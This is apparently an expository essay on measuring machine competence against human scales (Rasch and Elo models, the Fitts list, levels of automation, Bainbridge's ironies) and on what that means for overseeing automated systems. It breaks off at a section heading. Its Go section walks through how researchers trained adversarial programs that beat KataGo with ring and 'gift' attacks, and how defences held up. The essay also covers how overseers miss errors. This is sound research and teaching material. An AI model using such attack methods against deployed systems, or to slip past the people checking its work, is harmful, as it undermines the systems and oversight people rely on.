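# Measuring machine competence on human scales, and what it means for oversight

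## What a human-referenced scale is, and where oversight uses one

Overseeing an automated system means checking what it does and being able to approve, correct or stop it. The overseer may be a person or another system. How closely to check depends on how competent the machine is, and people usually judge that by comparing it with themselves. Go programs have ratings on the same scale as human players. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, publish the models' scores on university entrance and licensing exams. Researchers report how many hours of a programmer's work an AI agent can complete on its own, and regulators ask whether a driverless car drives as well as a competent and careful human.

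Each of these comparisons uses a human-referenced scale, whose units or levels come from what some group of people can do. That group, such as tournament players or everyone who sat the bar exam last July, is the scale's reference population. These scales are useful because everyone has a lifetime of experience with people. An employer who hears that an applicant passed the medical licensing exam will assume the applicant can do many things the exam didn't cover, such as read a thermometer. That assumption is nearly always safe with people, but whether it is safe with machines depends on how the scale works.

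### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens introduced the usual classification of scales, which sorts them by what one may do with the numbers. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place may have lost by a second or by ten minutes. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one plank twice as long as another.

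*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) sorts AI measurements the same way. A leaderboard of models is ordinal, a capability score from a statistical model of test answers could be interval, and training time or energy use is a ratio quantity.

People can easily read more into a human-referenced number than its scale allows. Percentiles are not an interval scale, although they look like one. If ability in a population follows a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes more than four times as much. Job levels (junior, senior, principal) only give an order. On a scale of working hours, a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour task, but a system that manages four-hour tasks is not necessarily twice as competent as one that manages only two-hour tasks.

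Perrier raises a more basic difficulty for comparisons between AI systems. Even an ordinal scale requires a consistent order. If system A beats system B on some tasks and loses to it on others, there may be no single scale on which to rank them. The same applies when B is a person.

### Scoring against people and scoring against tasks

A test score needs a point of comparison, commonly either other people's results or a fixed standard. In norm-referenced measurement, educators compare a student's result with those of an earlier group of test takers, called the norm group, according to W. James Popham, a specialist in educational measurement (New Learning Online, *Popham on the Types of Test*). A place in the top tenth of the class is a norm-referenced result. A criterion-referenced test instead compares the individual with a standard of performance set beforehand (Dziuban and Vickery, 1973,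 *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*). A driving test is criterion-referenced because a candidate's result doesn't depend on how the other candidates drove.

The distinction owes much to Robert Glaser of the University of Pittsburgh. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* recounts that during the Second World War he tested bomber-crew trainees with methods that mainly compared them with one another, and that in 1963 he questioned whether such methods suited teaching that succeeded. Comparing trainees with one another can mislead, because the best navigator in a bad class may still get the aircraft lost. Frederiksen and White describe norm-referenced tests as tools chiefly for selecting students and assessing the results of teaching, and criterion-referenced tests as a way to learn directly what knowledge and skills a student has.

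An overseer is mostly in the position of the bomber crew's commander. Knowing that a machine outranks 90% of candidates is of limited use without knowing which tasks it will get wrong. Criterion-referenced scoring helps with this, but the scale is still based on people. For example, a test of whether a system can do what a professional does in an hour has a fixed standard, which comes from professionals' performance.

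José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to evaluate intelligence in people, animals and machines, would like new tests to have an intrinsic scale, one that doesn't depend on who takes the test. As a fallback, he writes in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, testers can convert a machine's score into a percentile of the human distribution, which is at least better than using the human average as the threshold for "human-level performance". But the percentile depends on how much people vary. If nearly all adults score between 48 and 52 on a test, a machine that improves from 48 to 52 moves from near the bottom of the human distribution to near the top. The same gain would barely change its percentile on a test where adults range from 10 to 90.

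The choice of people to compare against also matters. On a medical exam, the 90th percentile of all adults is a very different score from the 90th percentile of medical students. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that test makers fit the items and scoring rules to the answers of one defined population, so a score can lose its meaning outside that population. They note that nobody would use the SAT, an American college entrance test for older adolescents, to assess young children.

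All of these scores record performance, which is what a system does on one occasion. An overseer wants to know about competence, the underlying capacity that performance is supposed to reveal. A student with a fever can fail an exam on material she knows well, and a student who has memorised the answer key can pass without knowing any of it. Researchers dispute how to separate performance from competence in machines, but at the least, success at one task can be a poor guide to success at another. Hernández-Orallo notes that computers reached superhuman chess in the late 1990s and needed about twenty more years, and completely different methods, to do the same at the "similar" game of Go.

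### The Rasch model

Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has a standard way to get from performances to an underlying ability. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The model gives each test taker one number, an ability *a*, and each task one number, a difficulty *d*. The chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

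When ability *a* equals difficulty *d*, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the task. The zero is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them. So if the model holds, *a* and *d* lie on an interval scale.

To use the model, a tester collects a grid of right and wrong answers from many test takers on many tasks, then uses a statistical procedure to find the values of *a* and *d* that best reproduce the grid. Once a person's *a* is known, the formula gives their chance of a right answer on every task with a known *d*, including tasks they have never tried, which puts the employer's inference about the thermometer in mathematical form.

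The test taker in the formula need not be human. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) starts from the same equation to compare people with question-answering programs, then extends it to several dimensions of skill. It notes that earlier work on language systems often used a single dimension, which assumes that difficulty and skill can each be described by one number.

### Difference in degree and difference in kind

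Under the formula, a person with *a* = 1 has about a 95% chance of passing an easy task with *d* = −2 and about a 27% chance of passing a hard task with *d* = 2. A machine might pass the easy task 60% of the time and the hard one 90% of the time.

No single value of the machine's ability, *a*, fits its records on both tasks, because the formula never gives a test taker a better chance on a harder task. The machine's record on the hard task implies an *a* of about 4.2, but a test taker with that ability would almost never fail the easy task. Its record on the easy task implies an *a* of about −1.6, and a test taker at that level would pass the hard task only about 3% of the time. The last column of the table shows the expected score on a test with 50 easy and 50 hard tasks.

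| Test taker | Easy task (d = −2) | Hard task (d = 2) | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a = 1 | 95% | 27% | 61 |
| Person with a = 2.1 | 98% | 52% | 75 |
| Person with a = 4.2 | 99.8% | 90% | 95 |
| Machine | 60% | 90% | 75 |

The machine and the person with *a* = 2.1 have the same total, but the person fails about 24 hard tasks and one easy one, while the machine fails 5 hard tasks and 20 easy ones. Passing hard tasks is evidence that a person can pass easy ones, but not that this machine can.

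The debate over machine competence is about whether machines differ from people in degree or in kind. If they differ in degree, machine and person have different values of *a*, but each task has the same *d* for both. The same tasks are hard for both, and one of them is further along the scale. A difference in kind means that the *d*'s differ, so different tasks are hard for the machine and no single position on the human scale describes it. The gaps between the *d*'s have to change, as they do here, where the "easy" task is the harder of the two for the machine. If every task were three units easier for the machine than for people, that would be equivalent to a higher *a*.

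Test makers faced this problem long before AI, when they asked whether an exam was fair to different groups of people. They require measurement invariance, which means that two test takers with the same level of the trait must have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues apply this requirement to language models. In the Rasch model, it means that each task has the same difficulty *d* for both groups. To check for violations, which psychometricians call differential item functioning, testers usually estimate the difficulties separately for each group, align the two scales and look for tasks whose difficulties still differ.

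This check can reveal large shifts in language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares test questions in English with their versions in other languages. On average across ten languages, 48% of the questions it tested from a school mathematics set were significantly easier or harder for the models than in English. Across that set and a broader knowledge test, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. This shows that a machine's *d*'s can change when the problem stays the same, but the comparison includes only models, so it does not settle how machines compare with people.

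Studies comparing models with people have had mixed results. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) fits separate Rasch models to people and to language models of the time. The two sets of difficulties had a correlation of 0.61 for questions about quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), and agreed less for some other types of question. In *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave models China's college entrance exam and found that a Rasch curve fitted the scores worse than a flat line at their average. Success hardly fell as questions got harder, and it varied widely among questions of similar difficulty. However, the difficulty ratings came from experts and AI judges, so the ratings may be responsible for part of the poor fit.

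In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models on four exams and compared the resulting question difficulties with those from real students. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both orders agree and 0 when they are unrelated, ran from 0.13 on medical licensing questions to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. This weak agreement looks like a difference in kind, though some of it could be a difference in degree. For 76% of the medical questions, at least nine in ten models answered correctly, which leaves little difference in difficulty to rank. The other three exams were harder for the models, and agreement there was still weak.

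Many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models, up to 70% of the hardest third on the medical exam. Easy questions that most of the models failed were very rare, at most 1.3% of the easiest third. So the hypothetical machine in the worked example is probably not typical on exam questions. But Li and colleagues counted an easy question only if more than half the models failed it. If each model failed different easy questions, the count would miss those failures, which matter to an overseer who has to deal with one particular model.

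### Four decisions in oversight

According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), developers and regulators use capability tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and the organisations that adopt it use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks. More decisions follow once the system is in use. Four decisions in oversight rely on a comparison with people. Readers can look for these four in each of the ten cases that follow, which range from the control rooms of the 1950s to the AI systems of 2026.

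1. How much autonomy to allow. It is natural to give a machine that performs like a senior employee the permissions of a senior employee. Perrier suggests that validated measurements could one day set levels of oversight or thresholds for licensing. In the worked example, a threshold of 75 points would admit both the person with *a* = 2.1 and the machine that fails two easy tasks in five.

2. What to check. Overseers have limited time and tend to spend it on the difficult cases. With the person who scores 75, a check of all the hard tasks covers about 24 of the 25 failures. With the machine it covers 5 of 25.

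3. Who is able to check. In most workplaces the checker stands higher on the same scale as the person whose work comes up for review, which suggests that nobody can check a machine that outscores everyone. If the difference is one of kind, this is too pessimistic for some tasks. A person with *a* = 1 has a lower total than the machine but solves 95% of the easy tasks, and so could catch most of its failures there, provided that spotting a wrong answer is no harder than finding the right one. On the hard tasks that person would be of little help.

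4. What evidence shows that the checking works. Validation of oversight means showing by test that the overseer catches the failures it is there to catch, for example by planting known errors and counting how many the overseer finds. The planted errors have to resemble the machine's own. An overseer who reviews only hard tasks, and reviews them perfectly, would find 96% of errors in a test modelled on the person who scores 75, and 20% of the errors that the machine actually makes.

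## Control rooms and cockpits: dividing work between people and machines

Around 1950, American air traffic controllers separated arriving aircraft by stacking them in holding areas, and in heavy traffic a flight sometimes waited several hours to land. The Air Navigation Development Board, the government body planning a better system, paid ten psychologists to study which parts of the work people should do. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University directed the group and edited its report.

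In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Fitts, Henneman and colleagues considered four possible systems. The first was fully automatic. In the second, machines did the work while people monitored them, ready to take over. In the third, people performed certain critical functions, and in the fourth, they stayed in charge of nearly everything, helped by better computers and displays. To choose among these, the group compared people and machines one ability at a time.

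### The Fitts list

The group considered people better at detecting faint light and sound, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling a relevant fact years later, inferring general rules from observations, and exercising judgement. It considered machines better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

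Some of these items were supported by measurements, such as the finding that the human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. For others, the group itself said the evidence was little better than informed opinion.

The list is an ordinal scale that ranks people above or below "present-day" machines on each ability, without giving the size of the difference. It compares machines with "humans" in general, or sometimes with a well-trained operator. Fitts and colleagues knew this was a weak basis for comparison. Their first research objective was to find out how well people perform particular control tasks, how much individuals vary, and how to measure human performance so that it could be meaningfully compared with a particular machine's. The ranking therefore came before most of the measurements that could have justified it. It did have one advantage over a single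 score, which was that it allowed people and machines to differ in kind.

Designers could apply the list by writing down every function of a planned system and giving each one to whichever side is better at it. The computer would calculate arrival times, and the controller would handle an aircraft with an unfamiliar emergency. This method later got the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". In the late 1990s the list and its variants were still the most widely used method of dividing work between people and machines.

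Fitts and colleagues advised against having people watch machines and step in when something unusual happens, although the recipe seems to imply that arrangement by giving routine work to the machine and judgement to the person. They called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert, and concluded that machines should, as a rule, monitor people. Their model was the railways, where people moved the traffic along and mainly automatic equipment guarded against collisions. The chairman of the committee that submitted the report expected readers to dispute this point, and said experiments could settle it.

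### Jordan's argument for complementarity

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the list but rejected the way designers used them.

1. To compare a person with a machine, a designer must describe the function in the same terms for both, and in practice these are the engineer's terms.
2. Once someone can describe a function that exactly, an engineer can build a machine that performs it better than a person.
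3. So the machine wins every comparison that a designer is able to make, and a designer who goes by comparisons will keep removing people from the system.
4. Yet systems still need people, for the work that nobody has managed to specify. Comparison can't explain this need, so it is the wrong basis for dividing the work.
5. People are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. Designers should therefore treat them as complementary, and ask how each can make up for what the other lacks.

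Fitts later accepted part of this. In 1962 he wrote that anyone who understood how a person performs a function should be able to build a machine that does it at least as well, and he called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

The weak point is step 2, which confuses describing what counts as success at a task with describing how to achieve it. The first is much easier. A tester can count how many aircraft an observer recognises without knowing how recognition works. The 1951 group could compare eyes with instruments in this way, and the eyes often won, so a comparison doesn't guarantee that the machine will win.

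Machine learning has since made the same gap a problem for step 4. Engineers now build programs that recognise faces by training them on examples, without specifying how to recognise a face. Machines can therefore do some tasks that nobody can specify.

The problem with step 5 is different. "Flexible but inconsistent" is itself a comparison, made on two scales instead of the one used in a simple ranking. Jordan has a case only against the single ranking, and a simpler argument for that case doesn't depend on machines being better at everything.

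Suppose a machine misses 10 faults in every 100 and an operator misses 20, and that a fault is caught if either of them notices it. If their misses are independent, the pair misses only 2 in 100. If the operator misses every fault that the machine misses, the pair misses 10, the same as the machine alone. The machine ranks above the operator in both cases, so the ranking doesn't show how far their misses overlap. An overseer needs to know that overlap, and a designer can measure it. So Jordan's conclusion is a good one, although his argument doesn't establish it.

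### Levels of automation

The Fitts recipe gives each function entirely to either a person or a machine, which suits some work badly. In the late 1970s, for example, an operator on a ship might steer an undersea robot arm by hand for one movement and leave the next to a computer. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied this kind of shared control and set out ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases the later version of the scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and adds what each level leaves for the overseer to do.

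| Level | What the computer does | What it leaves to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | All decisions and actions |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing, and noticing if a good option is missing |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting it or finding a better one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
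| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person vetoes | Objecting in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reviewing and repairing afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Knowing when to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to inform the person | Reviewing whatever it reports |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing while it runs |

The biggest step for oversight is probably from level 5 to level 6, because a level 5 system stops if the overseer doesn't respond, while a level 6 system carries on. From level 7 upwards, checking can only limit damage that is still reversible. At levels 4 and 5 a person still takes part in the decision, but may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. Researchers have also studied this bias in radiologists.

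These levels describe how much authority the designers have given a machine, which is easy to confuse with how competent it is. A company can run a bad system at level 10, so a high level doesn't show that the machine is good enough to have that authority.

A single level can also hide a lot, because a system may do one part of a job alone and leave another part entirely to people. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own degree of automation:

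- **Acquiring information.** The overseer still interprets the data, but may see only what the sensors and filters let through.
- **Analysing information.** The overseer still decides what to do, often on the strength of a prediction that is hard to check.
- **Selecting a decision.** The overseer accepts, rejects or vetoes a proposed action.
- **Carrying out the action.** The overseer watches the result and may be able to interrupt it.

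A system that tracks aircraft and predicts collisions but leaves the controller to choose and issue instructions is highly automated in the first two stages and hardly at all in the last two. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge such a design mainly by how it affects the controller's workload and awareness of the situation, and by whether it leads to complacency or loss of skill. They would also consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

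It is less clear that the models can predict those effects. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may poorly describe operators in complex systems, and that these models' predictions often don't match what happens in practice. The levels are better supported as a way to record what people and machines are each allowed to do.

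### Bainbridge's ironies

By the early 1980s, many people had the monitoring job that Fitts and colleagues had warned about. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how such jobs come about and why people struggle with them. She focused mainly on process industries, where operators control continuous or batch production from a control room.

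She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting quickly and smoothly, while a novice tends to make the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. The operator is also likely to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which calls for more skill than usual. If the output starts to swing, the operator may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy.

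Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the process was behaving. Someone who has to act seconds after an alarm doesn't have that time. General knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom the next generation could not replace.

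Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, according to the laboratory studies she cites. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by correcting for its effects until the fault is too large to control.

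Bainbridge argues that the monitor's task can be impossible. A plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make them, it is hard to see how it could be good enough to accept or reject them. This is convincing when the only way to check a decision is to make it again, but often there are other ways. An operator may be unable to calculate the best valve settings and still see that a tank is about to overflow. Bainbridge recommends displays that show target values, which make this sort of check easier. The task is impossible when a bad result is invisible or becomes visible too late.

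Her argument complicates any comparison between an operator and a machine, because a designer who makes one treats the operator's ability, the *a* of the Rasch model, as fixed. But the operator acquired that ability by doing the work that the machine is about to take over. If an operator deals with 1,000 disturbances a year and a new controller can handle 990 of them, the operator is left with the 10 that the controller can't handle. A test from before the change would overstate how well the operator will handle such cases a few years later.

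Bainbridge proposes letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight can't do that, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it. She would not build a plant where a failure can develop within seconds, no reliable automatic response exists, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also expects the most successful automation to need the greatest investment in training, since its operators get the least practice.

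Testing the overseer is difficult for similar reasons. Making the computer fail more often on purpose could keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warns that they would stop trusting it. This is a reason to plant errors in a simulator rather than in the live system. A simulator can contain only the faults that somebody has thought of, so an operator who catches them all has shown little about how they would handle unforeseen faults, which are a large part of the reason for keeping a person there.

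### Experiments on taking over

Regaining control takes time even for someone whose skills are intact. Fitts and colleagues describe a 1947 experiment in which pilots in flight wore blindfolds until they were disoriented. The experimenters then showed them either the instrument panel or the ground and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls when they used the instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. Those times exclude the rest of the recovery, and the pilots knew in advance that they would have to recover.

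*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested how well people take over and recover when automation fails. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task during which the automation failed several times. They worked at various levels of automation, which differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the displays, generated options, chose one and carried it out.

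During normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. But when the automation failed, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out those actions themselves. A company that compares designs only while everything works could therefore choose one that makes its overseers worse at handling failures.

The experiment also found that performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone, which is evidence against the idea that adding a person always helps. The laboratory sessions were short, so the recovery results probably reflect lost involvement in the task and don't measure how much skill people lose over years of monitoring.

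Other experiments suggest that the effect of automation depends on how busy the operator is. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, computer assistance made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single thing better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. An overseer with spare time may be able to check a machine's advice, but an overloaded one may need the machine to take over some of the work.

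### Replacing part of a job or changing it

Dividing work by the Fitts list assumes that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that this assumption is false, and that refining the list won't help, because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking which tasks should go to people and which to machines, Dekker and Woods would ask, "How do we make them get along together?"

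The 1951 report describes one such change, although it involved no automation. Traffic control centres had installed new boards for tracking flights, and in most centres the assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing. Assistants could help less, and they stopped learning the controller's job by watching. Fitts and colleagues expected that the authorities might soon have to open special schools for controllers. Comparing the old and new boards only as displays would not have revealed these effects.

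In 2014 Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list as a scientific theory of which functions designers automate. They argue that it fits practice, since machines mostly collect data and handle routine control while people keep diagnosis and planning. They also argue that it is simple and general, whereas theories of cooperation between people and machines are hard to refute and don't tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. De Winter and Dodou concede that some of the eleven statements may no longer hold because machines have improved so much.

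Their description of what designers do is broadly right, but it is a weak defence of the list as a guide. Designers naturally automate what machines do well and leave the remaining jobs to people, such as the operators in Bainbridge's control rooms, who may or may not be able to do them.

De Winter and Dodou also point out that the 1951 report anticipated many of the later criticisms, and on this point the text supports them. Fitts and colleagues warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose their skill in manual control, and that nobody can take over in an emergency without knowing the traffic situation just before it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) presents the field Fitts helped to found as an effort, from the beginning, to make people perform more reliably, like machines. That is hard to reconcile with the report's foreword, which endorses the principle that machines should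 be made for people. But the report's warnings about monitoring and skill are not among the list's eleven items, so a designer who used only the list would not have seen them.

Dekker and Woods's question is vague, as the defenders complain, but part of it is testable. A company could measure how well its operators handle the cases it plans to leave to them before it automates the others, then measure again a year later. If the score has not dropped, the machine really has replaced one part of the job.

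Cummings (2014) writes in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine* that there had been little progress in dividing roles between people and computers in more than 60 years. Researchers are now applying the literature on this problem to autonomous agents. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) covers groups of people and agents whose division of work can change. Drawing on earlier reviews, it recommends comparing several possible divisions and considering trust, cooperation and ethics as well as who performs which action. Palanque notes in *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming* that most earlier work paired one operator with one automated system, and proposes a framework for several operators and several systems.

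The number of systems one person oversees matters, but a level of automation doesn't specify it. Someone who approves the actions of a single agent at level 5 may have time to read each request. With twenty agents that each send one request a minute, the level is still 5, but the overseer has three seconds per request. The pilots in the 1947 experiment needed about half that time just to start moving the controls.

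## Go programs: superhuman ratings and losses to amateurs

A chess or Go rating gives each player a single number, whereas the Fitts list compares people and machines one ability at a time. By 2022 the best Go programs had estimated ratings far above the top professionals'. That year researchers found a way for much weaker players to beat these programs.

### The Elo rating

The physicist and chess player Arpad Elo devised the usual rating system, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If a player is D points ahead of an opponent, then

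expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Go games rarely end in a draw, so the expected score is effectively the chance of winning. Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance, and every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A player who is 1,000 points behind faces odds of 10^(1,000/400), or about 316, to 1, so their expected score is about 1/317, or 0.3%.

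The Elo formula is the Rasch model with the opponent's rating in place of the task difficulty *d*. One Rasch unit equals about 174 Elo points. Like the Rasch model, the formula predicts well only if a single number is enough to describe each player's skill.

Ratings can predict who will win only if strength is transitive: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. This fails in rock-paper-scissors if one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors. Each wins half of their games, so all three get the same rating, and the formula gives everyone a 50% chance in every game, even though every result is certain in advance.

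A rating also predicts results only if future opponents resemble past ones. Ratings are calculated from results, so a weakness that no opponent has exploited doesn't affect them.

### KataGo's estimated rating

David Wu's KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. The amount of search per move is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines.

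Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated KataGo's strength on a website's Elo scale for professionals, where the top player had 3,845 points. They started from an older program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 games against four leading professionals. They assumed it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, then used games between programs to place KataGo on the same scale. This gave KataGo about 2,740 points without search, the level of a weak professional, and about 4,500 with 512 search visits per move. The best human should win about 2% of games against a player rated 4,500.

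Every link in this chain depends on transitivity. That was a reasonable assumption, since Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger. The first link is also uncertain, because 20 wins out of 20 support only a win rate above 83% with 95% confidence.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. It started with a smaller network with random values and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It searched ahead much as KataGo does, but used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

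The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so it started against an early, weak version of KataGo without search. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The finished attacker won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, well above the number needed for superhuman play. With 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

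The attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level.

No single Elo rating fits both the attacker's wins against KataGo and its losses to novices. To win 97.3% of its games against KataGo, the attacker would need a rating about 620 points higher than KataGo's. But the attacker ranks below GnuGo, an old program that plays at 10 or 11 kyu, and Wang and colleagues place the former champion Lee Sedol about 2,070 points above GnuGo. A player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should win one game in 100,000. As in rock-paper-scissors, KataGo beats professionals, who beat novices, who beat the attacker, which beats KataGo.

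People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then played without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, a version of KataGo that another person had set up. By the Elo formula, that score would put him about 460 points above the program. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would be enough for a professional to beat virtually any opponent, human or machine. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

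### The blind spot

In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as at least one point next to it is empty. The opponent removes the whole group by filling the last empty point.

The attacker begins with a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, and the attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the stones inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. Its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game that Pelrine's team analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189, with a move that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found.

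Wu's explanation is that information passes around the ring inside the network, and the network can't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues tested whether the shape matters by changing one or two stones to break the ring, while keeping the best move and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. So the ring itself causes the error, though this doesn't prove Wu's explanation.

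Rings are rare in ordinary games, and few appeared in the games KataGo played against itself. Being stronger did not help, since methods that worked against the strongest version often failed against a very early one. The team thinks the early version made more unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do.

The program's skill differs in kind from a human's, because it beats professionals but has trouble saving the ring, which is easy for a novice.

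### Attempts at repair

The first repair was for a different weakness. An earlier attacker had beaten a version of KataGo that played without search by getting it to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and the earlier attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But in some standoffs the first player to move loses stones, so passing is the right choice, and another attacker learned to exploit the new rule. The ring attack came from training against KataGo with this rule in place.

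More search corrects only some of KataGo's blunders. In ten positions where it had blundered with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But in five positions from games that the fully trained attacker had won, it still chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a version of KataGo that used search. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

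Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was Wu's ongoing training of KataGo on positions from known attacks. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The last column of the table gives the computing power used to train the attacker as a share of that used to train the defended program.

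| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023) | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice on those attacks as well (May 2024) | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
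| Same | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. All the other attacks in the table use rings of stones, and the differences between them barely matter to a human defender.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of its games when the program from the nine rounds had 4,096 visits. The transformer result is weaker evidence about how much computing an attack needs, because that program had relatively little training and its attacker used nearly five times as much computing. But it rules out convolution as the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play is responsible, since an opponent with the same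 blind spot is unlikely to expose it.

### Whether the rating was wrong

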